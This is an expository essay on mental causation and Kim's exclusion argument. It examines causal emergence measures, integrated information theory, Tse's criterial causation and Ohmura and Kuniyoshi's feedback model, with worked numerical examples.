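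In *Reconciling emergences* (2020), Rosas, Mediano and colleagues define causal emergence using synergy. Synergy is information that several sources provide together but not separately, as the slip and the phone message did. They call a feature of a whole system causally emergent if it predicts something about the system's future that no part predicts by itself.

A row of lamps could light up at random at each step, except that the number of lit lamps nearly always stays even if it was even and odd if it was odd. Watching a single lamp gives no information about what any lamp will do next, but whether the number is even predicts whether it will be even at the next step. Rosas and colleagues call this causal decoupling, and compare such a feature to "a sort of statistical ghost". In another version, the lamps again light up at random, except that the first one lights if the number lit at the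 previous step was even. They call this downward causation, because the whole row determines what one lamp does.

But a device that worked this way would need a connection from every lamp to the circuit that controls the first one. Its behaviour is no more mysterious than the daughter's when she compares two numbers. The definition also requires that the feature add nothing once we know the complete state of all the parts, so the feature goes beyond the parts only when we consider them one at a time or in small groups. The physical cause in Kim's argument is the joint state of the neurons, so a feature can be emergent in this sense without affecting his argument.

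### Ten simulated birds

To test a feature V of a system with parts X₁, X₂ and so on, Rosas and colleagues calculate

Ψ = I(V now ; V next) − Σ I(Xᵢ now ; V next)

The first term measures how well the feature predicts itself, and the sum adds up how well each part alone predicts it. The feature is emergent if Ψ is above zero, but the test is inconclusive if Ψ is below zero.

They applied this to a simulated flock of ten birds, using a model devised by Craig Reynolds. Each bird flies towards the centre of the flock, matches its neighbours' direction and avoids its nearest neighbour. The feature is the flock's centre of mass. Without avoidance, the birds circle a slowly moving centre, and with strong avoidance they scatter. In between, flocks form and break up while the centre follows a smooth path, and only in this range did Ψ indicate emergence. When the birds scatter, the centre is hard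 to predict from its own past. When they circle, it is easy to predict from its past, but it can also be predicted well from any single bird.

The result for the circling birds depended on the formula. If ten birds carry the same information about the centre, Ψ subtracts it ten times instead of once. In *Improved estimators of causal emergence for large systems*, Sas, Rosas and colleagues (2026) reran the simulation with the same settings and then corrected for this repeated subtraction. For the circling birds, Ψ rose from −1.39 to 0.66 after the first correction. After the full correction it was higher than for the flocks that form and break up, so the most tightly coordinated flock now counts as the most emergent.

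They also analysed films of ten sweetfish swimming in a tank. Ψ was about zero without the correction and 0.98 with it. The separate test for downward causation gave negative values both times, so there was no sign that the school as a whole steered individual fish. Sas and colleagues say that measures of this kind capture statistical dependence, not causal mechanisms. Rosas and colleagues had made a similar point about recorded data, for which "causal" means only predictive, in the sense associated with the economist Clive Granger.

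Hoel thinks relying on prediction is a mistake because the information in a recording depends on how much the system happened to vary. If nobody touched a light switch all week, a recording would show zero bits of shared information between the switch and the bulb, even though the switch controls the bulb. Rosas and colleagues object that Hoel's method needs assumptions that researchers can rarely satisfy. Hoel's method is better for studying causes, but only theirs is practical for a brain.

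### A point in empty air

In *Causation, Information, and Synergy in the Multiscale Brain Hierarchy*, Yurchenko objects to the flock result on the grounds that a centre of mass cannot act. He points out that it may lie in empty space, where no observable event need occur. It may predict the flock's path better than any one bird does without causing anything.

The fact that the point is empty does not settle much. A ring's centre of mass lies in the hole, but the position of that centre affects whether the ring will topple off a shelf, because it depends on where all the ring's matter is. In the simulation, one rule sends each bird towards the centre of the flock, so moving the centre would change where the birds fly. But we can move the centre only by moving birds, because the program calculates it from their positions.

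The more important part of Yurchenko's objection is that prediction isn't causation. In Kim's comparison, each position of the moving shadow predicts the next very well without causing it.

Yurchenko makes the same point about temperature. He says it predicts a gas's behavior better than the speed of any one molecule does, but has no causal power. Hoel uses temperature to argue the opposite. Many different arrangements of molecules would have made a thermostat read 20°C, so he thinks the room's temperature is a better cause of that reading than the exact arrangement. An identity theorist could reply to both that a gas's temperature is the average energy of its molecules' motion, and has whatever effects that motion has.

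Yurchenko also imagines asking Alice to choose between an apple and an orange. In practice, a psychologist who knew her tastes might predict her choice better than a neuroscientist who had recorded her neurons, because brains are hard to read. But a complete record of her brain, together with the knowledge needed to interpret it, would predict her choice at least as well as the psychologist could, for the reason Aaronson gave. The success of that prediction wouldn't show that Alice's liking for oranges did nothing, because her liking may be part of what a complete record would contain.

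### A positive result from a brain

Rosas and colleagues tried their test on macaques, using recordings from 64 electrodes over a monkey's left hemisphere while it reached for things. They trained a program to estimate the position of the monkey's wrist from these signals, and used the estimate as the feature. Ψ was about 1.28 for predictions 8 milliseconds ahead, and it stayed positive up to about a fifth of a second. They took this to show that information about movement is an emergent feature of the cortex.

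A wrist hardly moves in 8 milliseconds, so a good estimate of its position will predict the next estimate whatever is causing the movement. The estimate also combines all 64 signals, while the test compares it with one electrode at a time. Finally, the estimate describes the wrist's position, which is quite different from a plan or a decision.

Suppose researchers could set the brain states of the woman who lay awake worrying. They might find that grouping thousands of firing patterns into "worrying" and "calm" raised Hoel's score. That would mean that most differences among the patterns have little effect on what her brain does next, and that people who talk about worries are describing something real. A therapist would then have good reason to target the worry rather than particular cells.

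However, an epiphenomenalist would expect the same result, for the reason Baumgartner gave about the monkey's plan. The score also would not show that the group was mental. The four-state system gains from grouping even though its states are not about anything, and the corrected value of Ψ is positive for a shoal of fish. The worry could simply be the coarse neural pattern, just as the monkey's plan could be.

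Her worry could have effects even if grouping brought no gain. A system in which every state has its own distinct effect gains nothing from grouping, but if her worry were identical to a single firing pattern in such a brain, it would have all of that pattern's effects.

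## Integrated information theory: information defined as causal power

Giulio Tononi, the psychiatrist and neuroscientist who worked with Hoel on causal emergence, also developed integrated information theory, a theory of consciousness. It defines information as a system's power to constrain its own past and future states, so information has causal power by definition. The question up to now has been whether information, defined independently of its effects, has any. *What Is Consciousness?* contrasts this sense of information with Shannon's. Information in this sense also differs from semantic content, since a system can constrain its own states without those states being about anything.

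According to the review *Integrated information theory* (2026), the theory grew out of the hypothesis that brain activity should be unified and varied in the same way as experience. Each experience comes as a whole and is one of a vast number the person might have had.

### Two gates that copy each other

*Integrated information theory (IIT) 4.0* (Albantakis, Barbosa and colleagues, 2022) sets out the current version of the theory. Two logic gates, A and B, can illustrate it. Each gate is either on or off, and at every step it takes the state the other had one step earlier. In this example, A starts on and B starts off.

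1. **The next state.** A will be off and B on. The pair has four possible states, so by chance this one would have a probability of 1/4, and the present state raises it to 1. The theory multiplies the new probability by the logarithm of the increase, which gives 1 × log₂(1 ÷ 1/4) = 2.
2. **The previous state.** Only one earlier state, A off and B on, could have led to the present one. The same calculation gives 2 again.
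3. **The cut.** Replace the signal from A to B with a coin toss. B is now on at the next step only half the time, so the predicted state has a probability of 1/2, and the loss is log₂(1 ÷ 1/2) = 1. If we replace both signals, the probability falls to 1/4 and the loss is 2. The theory uses the cut that does the least damage per connection. Here both kinds cost 1 per connection, and a rule for ties selects the larger total. The pair's integrated information, written φ, is therefore 2.
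4. **The choice of system.** The theory compares φ across all overlapping sets of gates. A by itself scores 0, because its next state depends only on B. If a third gate received signals from A and sent none back, the three together would also score 0, because a part that cannot affect the rest does not belong to the system. The pair wins.

The first step resembles Hoel's effective information, since both involve setting the system to every state equally often. But Hoel averages over all the states, whereas this calculation concerns only the system's current state.

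The winning set is called a complex, and less integrated sets that overlap with it do not count as entities. Albantakis and colleagues give an example with three noisy units. One unit scores 0.06, a pair scores 0.17 and all three score 0.13, so the pair forms the complex.

The theory then lists everything that the parts of the complex constrain. A being on fixes the state of B one step earlier and one step later, which counts as 1. This cause and this effect fall on the same gate in the same state, which counts as another 1. B also contributes 2, so the total, written with a capital Φ, is 4. *Quantum Superpositions of Conscious States in a Minimal Integrated Information Model* (McQueen, Durham and Müller, 2023) gives this figure for all four states of the pair.

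The theory's central claim is that an experience is identical to such a structure of causes and effects, and that Φ measures how much experience there is. This implies that two gates are very slightly conscious. In 2023, 124 researchers signed a letter calling the theory pseudoscience because of implications like this. Calculating Φ for a brain is also infeasible. McQueen and colleagues mention a three-unit system whose structure contains 60 relations, and a five-unit system whose structure contains more than 13,000.

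The pair's score has changed since version 4.0. Mayner, Marshall and Tononi (2025), in *Intrinsic cause-effect power*, also require a system to have alternative states open to it, which they measure as −log₂ of the probability of the predicted state. If the gates copy perfectly, that probability is 1 and the measure is 0, so the pair now scores 0, because φ cannot exceed its smallest ingredient. If each gate copies correctly only 75 per cent of the time, the probability of the predicted state is 0.75², or about 0.56, and φ is 0.56 × log₂(0.56 ÷ 0.25), or about 0.66. *System-level nonequivalence between integrated information and expected free energy* (2026) confirms this figure and finds that the score peaks at a reliability of about 77 per cent.

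This revision makes it doubtful that the theory is about causal power in the ordinary sense. Flipping A in the perfect pair always changes B at the next step, which on Woodward's account is a very clear case of causation. Mayner and colleagues grant that an experimenter could discover the rule of a single self-copying gate by setting it on and off. They reply that for the gate itself there is only ever one option, so it makes no difference to itself. But the exclusion argument concerns the ordinary kind of causal power, which a perfectly reliable mechanism has in full.

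### Only what exists can cause

Tononi, Albantakis and colleagues (2022), in *Only what exists can cause*, apply the theory to action. Their argument, applied to the woman who decided to stop worrying, goes as follows:

1. To exist physically is to have cause–effect power, which means being able both to make a difference and to be affected.
2. A complex has this power over itself, so it exists for itself. Rocks, bodies and tables exist only for a conscious observer.
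3. A neuron can contribute its power to only one such entity. Otherwise we would count the same power twice.
4. So while the woman is conscious, her experience exists, and the neurons that support it do not *also* exist in their own right.
5. Only what exists in its own right can properly cause anything.
6. So her decision, which is part of her experience, turns her attention to the train journey, and her neurons do not.

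Tononi and colleagues contrast someone who raises a hand to ask a question with someone whose hand rises in deep sleep because of a burst of activity in the spinal cord. They say the first movement begins in a large conscious entity, while the second begins in many tiny entities, which they call dust. They describe a rock rolling downhill into an empty car as dust causing dust.

This is a direct answer to Kim's exclusion argument. Tononi and colleagues agree with him that there is room for only one cause, but they remove the physical base instead of the mental state. List and Menzies also let a higher-level cause exclude a lower one, but they don't deny that the monkey's neurons exist. Tononi and colleagues define "physical" as having cause–effect power and identify the experience with a structure of cause–effect power, so they don't think they are letting something non-physical interfere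 with the brain.

They accept that a good enough model could predict what the woman does neuron by neuron, but reply that prediction is not causation. They illustrate this with two identical rows of dominoes that one push sets off together. Each falling domino in the first row predicts the fall of the next domino in both rows, but knocks over only the one in its own row.

The comparison with dominoes undermines the claim that neurons have no causal power. If we remove a domino from the first row, the second row still falls, which is how we know that the first row did not cause it to fall. Neurons pass this test, because silencing one may stop the neurons that depend on it from firing. The theory depends on neurons having such effects, since every calculation starts from a table of what each unit does when a researcher sets the others. It is odd to derive the power of the whole from the powers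 of the neurons and then conclude that the neurons have none.

Tononi and colleagues would answer that the table is only a tool for an observer, and that neurons can still be causes in a secondary, observer-relative sense. But Kim could restate his argument in those terms. If the neurons were sufficient, as secondary causes, for the hand to rise, we could ask again what the decision adds.

### A frog with two neurons

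In *Integrated Information is not Causation*, Sánchez-Cañizares (2023) discusses an imaginary frog that Matteo Grasso and other supporters of the theory used in 2021 to try to show what a whole adds. One of the frog's central neurons fires when there is a bug on the left, and the other fires when there is a bug on the right. A large predator sets off both, and the frog jumps over it. The comparison is with two simpler frogs side by side, one that detects only left-hand bugs and one only right-hand bugs. In front of the predator, each jumps its own way, and both escape by luck. Grasso and colleagues argue that a reductionist, who considers neurons one at a time, can't distinguish the lucky pair from the frog with a predator detector.

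Sánchez-Cañizares replies that no sensible reductionist considers neurons that way. The two neurons in one frog are connected to the same body, while neurons in two different frogs are not. A reductionist can include these connections in the physical description, which then contains everything that made the jump happen. This seems right, because although the pair of neurons does something that neither does alone, Kim's physical cause was always the neurons in their actual arrangement.

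### Circular definitions

The philosophers Matthew Baxendale and Garrett Mindt argued in a 2018 article that the exclusion problem threatens integrated information theory, and that the theory needs a different account of causation to escape it. Mindt's doctoral thesis, *Reducing Uncertainty* (2019), reprints the article. Sánchez-Cañizares also credits them with the objection that the theory is circular because it defines information by causation and causation by information. They propose separating the two notions and adopting an interventionist account of causation.

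Supporters of version 4.0 can fairly reply to the charge of circularity that its probabilities describe what happens when someone *sets* a system to a given state, which can be understood without a concept of information. Information is then calculated from the results. But this makes "information" a name for one kind of causal power, so the claim that information has causal power is true by definition and doesn't show whether the father's message or the content of the woman's worry has any. Yurchenko's condition, that information must have causal power beyond that of matter, concerns information in a sense that leaves open whether it has such power.

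Interventionism would also support less than Tononi wants. Even if Woodward's answer to Baumgartner succeeds, the neurons qualify as causes under his test along with the decision.

### Prior commitments

The philosopher Matthew Owen examined the same problem in a 2020 article with the same title as Ukachoke's work, *The causal efficacy of consciousness*. He imagines a mother who wants her son to learn to be charitable. She wires him to a device, and when the collection plate comes round she presses a button. A shock opens his hand and the money drops in. The boy may also want to give, but his wanting plays no part. The exclusion argument implies that our wishes likewise play no part in what we do.

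Owen argues that the theory's answer depends on what its supporters already believe about minds and matter. He distinguishes three versions:

- On the reductive version, consciousness is identical to the causal structure. Owen thinks the exclusion problem still threatens it, because the mechanisms in the brain produce the effects and it is hard to see what the structure adds.
- On the non-reductive version, consciousness depends on the physical but is not identical to the structure. If its supporters keep causal closure, the exclusion argument applies in full.
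- On the non-physicalist version, consciousness is more fundamental than the physical, and closure is false. This avoids the exclusion argument but raises the problem of what pairs a non-physical mind with one body and not another. Owen offers an answer in other work.

Supporters cannot retreat to epiphenomenalism, since they equate existence with causal power and an experience without effects would not exist.

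Tononi's later position is closest to the reductive version, but adds that the neurons do not exist as competing causes. This removes Owen's worry only for someone who can believe that claim. However, one of Owen's arguments against identifying experience with causal structure is weak. He says that we are immediately certain of our experiences but not of any causal structure in our brains, so the two must differ. By the same reasoning, water would not be H₂O, because a child can be certain there is water in her glass without being certain of anything about hydrogen.

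### Assuming what needs proof

*Integrated Information Theory 4.0 is both Weakly Panpsychist and Strongly Dualist* objects more bluntly that the theory assumes mental causation when it ought to prove it. The theory starts from the fact that experience exists, which nobody can doubt while having an experience, and adds that to exist is to have cause–effect power. But the first statement uses "exist" in Descartes's sense, for what is present to a mind, and the second uses it for physical things. An epiphenomenalist can therefore agree that her pain certainly exists and deny that it does anything.

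Tononi and colleagues adopt the second statement as part of what they take to be a good explanation of experience. They do not claim to have proved it, and they want people to judge the theory by how well it accounts for the evidence. This is a common and legitimate way to do science. But an epiphenomenalist would expect the same evidence, because on her view experience follows the state of the brain just as closely. Baumgartner made a similar complaint about Woodward's revised definition.

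The accusation of dualism is less convincing. It relies on the distinction between what exists for itself and what exists for an observer, but Tononi and colleagues identify experience with a single structure and deny that the neurons exist in addition to it. Some critics call the theory idealist, which seems more accurate.

### Four ways to move a hand

Some evidence supports the theory. The cerebellum contains far more neurons than the cortex, yet people can lose it without any direct effect on consciousness. According to the theory, this is because the cerebellum's modular wiring integrates little information. Researchers have also found that the cortex's internal causal interactions break down in dreamless sleep and under anaesthesia. These findings concern where and when consciousness occurs, not whether it causes anything.

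Tononi and colleagues propose comparing four hand movements. In the first, a tap on the biceps tendon triggers a reflex. In the second, a magnetic pulse stimulates the motor cortex. In the third, people move whenever they feel the urge, and in the fourth, they move to choose which charity will receive a donation. The theory predicts that the causes of the last two movements lie within the main complex, probably towards the back of the cortex, and that the choice of charity has the larger and stronger cause. If researchers found this, we would learn where deliberate movements begin. But an identity theorist or an epiphenomenalist could accept the result and say that neurons in that region began them.

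### Neurons that are silent but connected

Albantakis and colleagues describe three small devices that behave identically, each counting to eight as an electronic tollbooth might count coins. Because their internal wiring differs, the first has a Φ of 21.01 and the second 3.64, while the third is not a single entity. They conclude that an unconscious system could in principle do anything that a conscious one does. It does not follow that consciousness is causally idle, any more than it followed that the fire that weakened the roof beam was.

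The theory implies that a silent neuron contributes to experience as long as it can fire, which is harder to reconcile with mental causation. Albantakis and colleagues distinguish an *inactive* unit, which is off but could have been on, from an *inactivated* one, which someone has fixed in the off position. In their network of five units, Φ is 10.79 when all five are working and the fifth is on, and somewhat higher when the fifth is inactive. When the fifth is inactivated, the complex shrinks to four units and Φ falls to 3.31. By the same reasoning, an intact cortex that is almost entirely quiet could support an experience, perhaps one of empty space, but would support none if its cells were disabled.

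To test this, researchers would have to disable cells that were going to stay silent anyway and find out whether the person's experience changed. Suppose the woman is staring at her dark ceiling, and a researcher disables a group of her cells for one second in which they would not have fired. If he disturbs nothing else, her other neurons and the muscles she speaks with receive the same signals as they would have otherwise. If he asks her whether anything has changed, she will therefore give the same answer as if he had left the cells alone. If he disables them for long enough that one of them would have fired, her answer may change, but any theory of the brain would predict that.

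So the theory implies that her experience differs within that second, perhaps greatly, while nothing she says or does can differ. A supporter can reply that two different experiences may cause the same words. But if she says that nothing has changed, she will be wrong and have no way of finding out. Epiphenomenalists have the same trouble explaining how people know about their own pains.

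## A network that changes its own connections: acting on later states

Disabling the woman's silent cells for one second would not change what she said, because no signal was about to make them fire. A silent cell's state matters only if a signal comes, and a brain has a vast number of settings like this. If it can alter them, it can affect what it does next without any state having to act on itself.

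Peter Tse, a neuroscientist at Dartmouth College, developed this idea into a theory of mental causation in his 2013 book *The Neural Basis of Free Will*. He restates it in a later chapter, *Two Types of Libertarian Free Will are Realized in the Human Brain*.

### A unit that stops needing both inputs

A neuron receives signals at synapses, the junctions where other neurons release chemicals onto it. Signals at some synapses affect it more than others, and modellers represent this by giving each synapse a weight. The neuron fires only if the signals arriving at about the same moment add up to a threshold. Tse calls such a condition a criterion. In what he calls criterial causation, neurons reset one another's criteria, and later signals cause firing only if they meet the new criteria.

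Suppose a unit has a threshold of 1 and two inputs, each with a weight of 0.6. Then activity in a third cell raises both weights to 1.1:

| Signals that arrive | Total at weights of 0.6 | Total at weights of 1.1 |
|---|---|---|
| neither | 0 (silent) | 0 (silent) |
| one | 0.6 (silent) | 1.1 (fires) |
| both | 1.2 (fires) | 2.2 (fires) |

Raising the weights changed which later signals would make the unit fire, but did not itself make it fire. The unit no longer needs both inputs.

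Most neuroscientists think that lasting changes of this kind underlie learning. Tse makes the more unusual claim that neurons also change one another's weights temporarily, within milliseconds, and that this resetting matters more to how a brain processes information than firing does. He compares it to speech, in which the mouth takes a shape just before the air passes through, and the shape determines the sound.

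A physical criterion can also correspond to something in the world. A cell that helps an animal recognise faces fires when enough signals reach it together, and the cells before it are wired so that this normally happens when a face is in view. Tse concludes that signals meeting the physical criterion also meet an informational one, such as "is a face". In *Neural Basis of Free Will*, a review of Tse's book, Bishop summarises the process in three stages: neurons set new criteria, variable and partly random signals arrive, and the signals either meet the criteria or don't. Chance can affect the first two stages but not the third.

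Tse thinks this requires an addition to Woodward's interventionist account. To test whether A causes B, a researcher should hold constant both B's other causes and the criteria that govern B's response. Changing those criteria is also an intervention, and its effect may come much later. Tse's example is a booby trap in a pharaoh's tomb that kills archaeologists thousands of years after the builders set it. The point is right, but the addition seems small, because Woodward's causal diagrams can already include the connection weights as a variable. In Dretske's terms, the weights are structuring causes.

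### How this avoids self-causation

Tse agrees that a thought cannot change the firing that constitutes it. He argues that a mental event affects the criteria that later signals must meet, and so affects the physical basis of later mental events.

For example, the activity that constitutes the woman's decision at 11.02 could change the weights on other cells. If her colleague's face comes to mind at 11.05, the signals that would have started more worrying at 11.00 may now be too weak to do so.

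Neurons reset one another even in a sleeping animal, so Tse adds that control also requires the circuits for planning and deliberation to be able to set the criteria for other circuits. If someone asks a man to name a female politician with red hair, the request sets three conditions, and cells in his memory networks become more or less responsive accordingly. He might answer "Angela Merkel", but Tse thinks he might say "Margaret Thatcher" if we could rerun the moment. Slower changes let people alter themselves on a larger scale. Dartmouth's profile of Tse, *On a Mission to Defend Free Will* (2024), uses the example of deciding to learn Arabic, which eventually gives the learner a nervous system that can process the language.

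Tse also uses this against the philosopher Galen Strawson, who argued that nobody is ultimately responsible for what they do. Strawson's reason was that people act as they do because of the way they are, and to be responsible for that they would have to have made themselves. In a 2013 review of *The Neural Basis of Free Will*, the philosopher Neil Levy replies that Strawson already assumed that people change themselves, but argued that each change depends on how the person was beforehand, and so on back to genes and upbringing. Levy seems to be right about responsibility. But a decision can be a cause even if it was itself caused, so the regress does not show that the woman's decision had no effect on her weights.

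### Why Tse also needs chance

Avoiding self-causation does not answer Kim's exclusion argument, which also applies to later effects. The neural base of the woman's decision seems to be enough to change the weights. Tse accepts that the decision would have no causal role if physical causes were sufficient for their effects, but he denies that they are.

In standard quantum theory, a physical state fixes the probabilities of several outcomes but not which of them occurs. Tse infers that no particular outcome has a sufficient cause, so Kim cannot exclude other causes on the grounds that one is already sufficient. He also argues that, if there is real chance, no conclusion follows from Kim's premises, because physical laws determine a set of *possible* events, whereas a mental state depends on the brain's *actual* state. He compares this to reasoning from "all men are mortal" and "Socrates is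 a robot".

Tse thinks that chance at the atomic scale affects whole neurons. Single magnesium atoms, for example, block the channels of NMDA receptors, and he says that randomness there makes the timing of spikes random too. Since neurons respond to signals that coincide, a small change in timing can change which cells fire next. The synaptic weights then let some possible chains of events continue and stop others. This is why Tse says that information is not a force and that mental causation, as Dartmouth quotes him, works "more like a filter". In a deterministic world only one chain of events would be possible, so he thinks there would be nothing to filter.

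Levy calls this argument badly confused. He says causal closure is the claim that physics is causally complete, whether or not it is deterministic. Tse answers that Kim and others did write "sufficient" into their definitions, and that Kim needs the word to rule out a second cause. This is a fair reading of Kim. The philosopher David Papineau had already noticed the problem and restricted closure to effects that have a sufficient physical cause. Tse objects that this restriction makes quantum events sound unexplained, even though physics specifies their probabilities very precisely.

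That precision counts against him, as the unit with two inputs shows. If each signal arrives half the time, purely by chance and independently of the other, the unit fires one time in four with weights of 0.6 and three times in four with weights of 1.1. The weights greatly affect the odds, but a weight is a physical feature of a synapse, and someone who knew the weights and the chance of each signal could calculate the odds without knowing what the signals meant. For the meaning to add anything, the odds would have to differ from those that the physical facts imply. Tse does not think they do, since he says that every chain the filter lets through obeys the laws of physics.

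Chance also seems unnecessary for the most plausible part of his account. Even if the arrival of every signal had been settled at the beginning of the universe, a lone signal would still fire the unit at one setting but not at the other. The criteria would still make a difference to whether the unit fires, so the weak claim about information holds in a deterministic world. Adding chance would not be enough to establish the strong claim.

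### Levy and Bishop on what is missing

Levy praises Tse's account of how neurons work but thinks it describes the background to the problem of mental causation without solving it. Everyone in the debate agrees that brains contain physical circuits that respond only to some patterns. The question is how mental properties can matter *as* mental properties when those circuits seem to be enough on their own.

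Levy suggests that the neuroscience might make an identity theory more attractive. Tse is reluctant to accept one because he thinks pain would then have effects only through its physical side and not because it hurts. But if hurting is the same property as the neural one, pain has no separate physical side. Elsewhere in the chapter, Tse identifies mental events with acts of decoding patterns. He denies that these are events at the level of neurons or particles, because many different arrangements of particles would count as the same pattern for the decoder. List and Menzies give a similar reason for calling the monkey's plan, rather than its exact firing pattern, the cause of the reach, and sceptics can make the same reply to Tse.

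Bishop mainly objects to Tse's claim that neurons "assess" information and make decisions, because these words describe what people do. When Sally is choosing a car, she assesses its fuel economy by understanding what the figures mean. In a neuron, an electrical potential either reaches a threshold or does not. Bishop calls using the same word for both the "personification equivocation". Without it, he says, Tse's account makes human action no different in kind from a thermostat switching on the air conditioning, except that this thermostat can somehow change its own threshold.

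Even that exception is not very impressive, since many household thermostats lower their own setting at night and nobody thinks they have a will. An identity theorist could still reply to Bishop that Sally's assessing consists of many potentials reaching thresholds, so the mechanism does not replace her judgement. But that reply needs an argument, and Tse's use of the same word for both the neuron and the person makes it look as if he has already given one.

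Tse's best attempt to find a role for the mental as such concerns attention. Someone watching a flock of identical birds can choose one and follow it, though nothing about that bird makes it stand out. Tse argues that voluntary attention can only select from what is conscious, and that an animal without conscious experience therefore could not follow the bird. An epiphenomenalist would answer that the neural activity which produces the experience does the selecting.

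### Three claims that cannot all be true

Yoshiyuki Ohmura and Yasuo Kuniyoshi, of the Department of Mechano-Informatics at the University of Tokyo, try to build the missing mechanism in a computer. Ohmura and Kuniyoshi (2024), in *Mental causation in a physical world*, start from three claims:

1. In physics, a cause and the thing it affects are different physical entities.
2. The mind affects the body or the brain.
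3. The mind is not a physical entity separate from the brain.

Any two of these claims rule out the third. If the mind affects the brain and causes must be separate from what they affect, the mind has to be a separate thing, which the third claim denies. Epiphenomenalists reject the second claim, that the mind affects the brain. Ohmura and Kuniyoshi reject the first, that causes must be separate from what they affect, an assumption they find in Princess Elisabeth's question about how a soul could push a body.

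They call the result self-causation, but they mean something different from what Tse rules out. They count a process as self-causation if its cause and effect share the same physical parts, so the motor cortex controlling a muscle does not qualify. Their definition does not require the cause and effect to occur at the same moment, and in their model a network's state at one step changes its connections at the next.

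### An error that belongs to two modules

Ohmura and Kuniyoshi's mechanism is negative feedback. A thermostat compares a room's temperature with a setting and acts to reduce the difference, called the error. Someone outside the thermostat chooses the setting. Similarly, for most artificial neural networks, a programmer supplies the right answers and an algorithm adjusts the connections until the network's answers match them. Ohmura and Kuniyoshi want an error that depends on the network alone.

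They treat the brain as a set of modules, each a group of neurons that turns inputs into outputs. One module alone cannot supply an error, because the only equation it yields is that it equals itself, which is always true. With two modules, we can ask whether the order in which they act matters. If it does not, the two commute. For example, putting on a hat and putting on gloves commute because either can go first, but putting on socks and putting on shoes do not.

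The smallest example uses two modules with four connections each, which we can write as tables of numbers, or matrices, with a semicolon between the rows:

A = [1 1; 0 1] and B = [1 0; 1 1]

Given two numbers, A replaces the first with their sum, and B replaces the second with their sum. If we start with (1, 0) and apply B and then A, we get (1, 1) and then (2, 1). If we apply A first, (1, 0) stays as it is, and B then turns it into (1, 1). The order matters. To measure how much, we multiply the matrices both ways and subtract:

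AB − BA = [2 1; 1 1] − [1 1; 1 2] = [1 0; 0 −1]

The error is the sum of the squares of these four numbers, which is 2.

The next step is to find how fast the error would rise if we strengthened each connection in A. For the connection in the top right corner, the rate is 4, and for the other three it is 0. The usual method, gradient descent, moves each connection in the opposite direction by a small fraction of its rate. With a fraction of 0.1, the top right connection falls by 0.4, from 1 to 0.6, and nothing else changes. Now

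AB − BA = [0.6 0; 0 −0.6]

and the error is 0.36 + 0.36 = 0.72. Another step reduces it to about 0.26. If we kept going, A would approach [1 0; 0 1], which leaves every input unchanged and so commutes with everything. The feedback alone would therefore satisfy the equation by making A useless, which means that a network needs some other task as well.

### The simulation

Ohmura and Kuniyoshi gave their network such a task. It had to learn to turn one small picture of a letter into another. The pictures showed the 26 letters of the alphabet in 12 fonts and seven colours. The network encoded each picture as two lists of 32 numbers. One module replaced the first list with the corresponding list for the target picture, and the other replaced the second. Applying both modules in either order should produce the target picture, but the basic task doesn't guarantee this.

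Ohmura and Kuniyoshi trained the network from the same initial connections in two conditions. In one, training reduced only the difference between the network's picture and the target. In the other, extra feedback also reduced the order error, which is the difference between the results of applying the modules in the two orders. Without this feedback, the order error grew during training and had a median of 0.056. With it, the error fell towards zero and had a median of 0.000176, about 320 times smaller. They took 100 measurements in each condition, and their test statistic shows that every error with feedback was smaller than every error without it.

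An error defined over two modules can guide changes in the connections inside them. This is unsurprising, since programmers often train networks to satisfy several conditions at once. But unlike the limit on Rolls's memory network, the error is part of the mechanism, because a line of the program calculates it and switching that line off changes what the connections do.

However, the programmers chose the equation. Ohmura and Kuniyoshi say they do not address how a brain would choose one for itself. They also say they have no evidence of such feedback in a brain, but that there is none against it.

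### What the whole adds to the arithmetic

The matrices also show why a sceptic need not be impressed. Call the top right connection of A *b* and the bottom left connection of B *g*. If the other six connections keep their values, the error is 2*b*²*g*², and each step of the feedback replaces *b* with

*b* − 0.1 × 4*bg*²

With *b* and *g* both equal to 1, the new value is 0.6, which can be predicted by multiplication without the concept of commuting. When all eight connections vary, the formula is longer but still contains only their strengths. Every step is arithmetic on the connections, so the failure of the modules as a whole to commute seems to describe the process rather than add a further force.

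Ohmura and Kuniyoshi first reply that Kim imagined the higher level acting directly on the lower one, which would give each effect two causes. In their model, the neurons change their own synapses in response to an error at the level of the modules. They regard this as a single mechanism that avoids overdetermination. They add that only a description at the level of modules can express the error, but the formula 2*b*²*g*² seems to be a counterexample. A description of the connections alone might still leave out that this quantity measures whether order matters, which is why the system reduces it and not another. That is a good reason to keep the higher-level description, but Kim never denied that such descriptions are useful.

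A brain would also need something to work out the error, presumably neurons that compare what the modules produce in the two orders and send signals to the synapses. If those neurons lie outside the modules, their influence on the synapses looks like the motor cortex's influence on a muscle, which Ohmura and Kuniyoshi do not count as a whole acting on its parts.

### Changing the equation

Ohmura and Kuniyoshi change their argument in later papers. In *Defining causal mechanism in dual process theory and two types of feedback* (2026), they concede that a whole cannot be the cause, because it cannot change unless its parts do. They now say that the cause is a change in the equation that the feedback enforces.

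Suppose the system now requires A to undo whatever B does, instead of requiring A and B to commute, so that AB should equal [1 0; 0 1]. With the original connections, the squared error is 3. One gradient step of 0.1 changes all four connections in A, which becomes [0.8 0.6; −0.2 0.8], and reduces the error to 0.92. The modules are the same as before, so the connections change differently only because the equation is different.

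This is an improvement because it avoids Baumgartner's objection to mental causes, which was that nobody can change a monkey's plan while holding its neural pattern fixed. A researcher can change the equation while holding all eight connections fixed, and then see what happens to them. So the equation passes even a strict version of the interventionist test.

It passes because the equation does not supervene on the connections it affects, so something else has to store it. In *Causal Stance*, Ohmura and Kuniyoshi (2026) accept this and say that the higher level includes additional physical entities that select and order the modules' functions. The cause is therefore the state of a further physical system that acts on the modules from outside. This is plausible, but it is no longer a clear case of a whole acting on its parts. Kim could also ask whether the equation contributes anything beyond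 the physical state that stores it.

Ohmura and Kuniyoshi maintain that Kim's argument does not apply to their model. They say in the abstract of *Whole-to-parts causation mechanism* (2026) that he did not consider a hierarchy of several higher-level functions with feedback between the levels. But his argument does not depend on how many higher-level items there are. If A, B and the equation all have physical bases, the question is whether those three bases together are sufficient for the next change in the connections, and in the simulation they are.

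### Two sets of laws

Ohmura and Kuniyoshi introduced the full version of their theory, the dual-laws model, in 2025. In *Avoiding Epiphenomenalism in Theories of Consciousness* (2026), they describe a system with separate laws at two levels. At the lower level, neurons and synapses change according to their present states, the feedback error, and signals from a circuit that handles the senses, movement and keeping the body alive. At the higher level, another circuit changes the equations by selecting and ordering modules. This circuit works more slowly, so the feedback has time to reduce one error before the equation changes.

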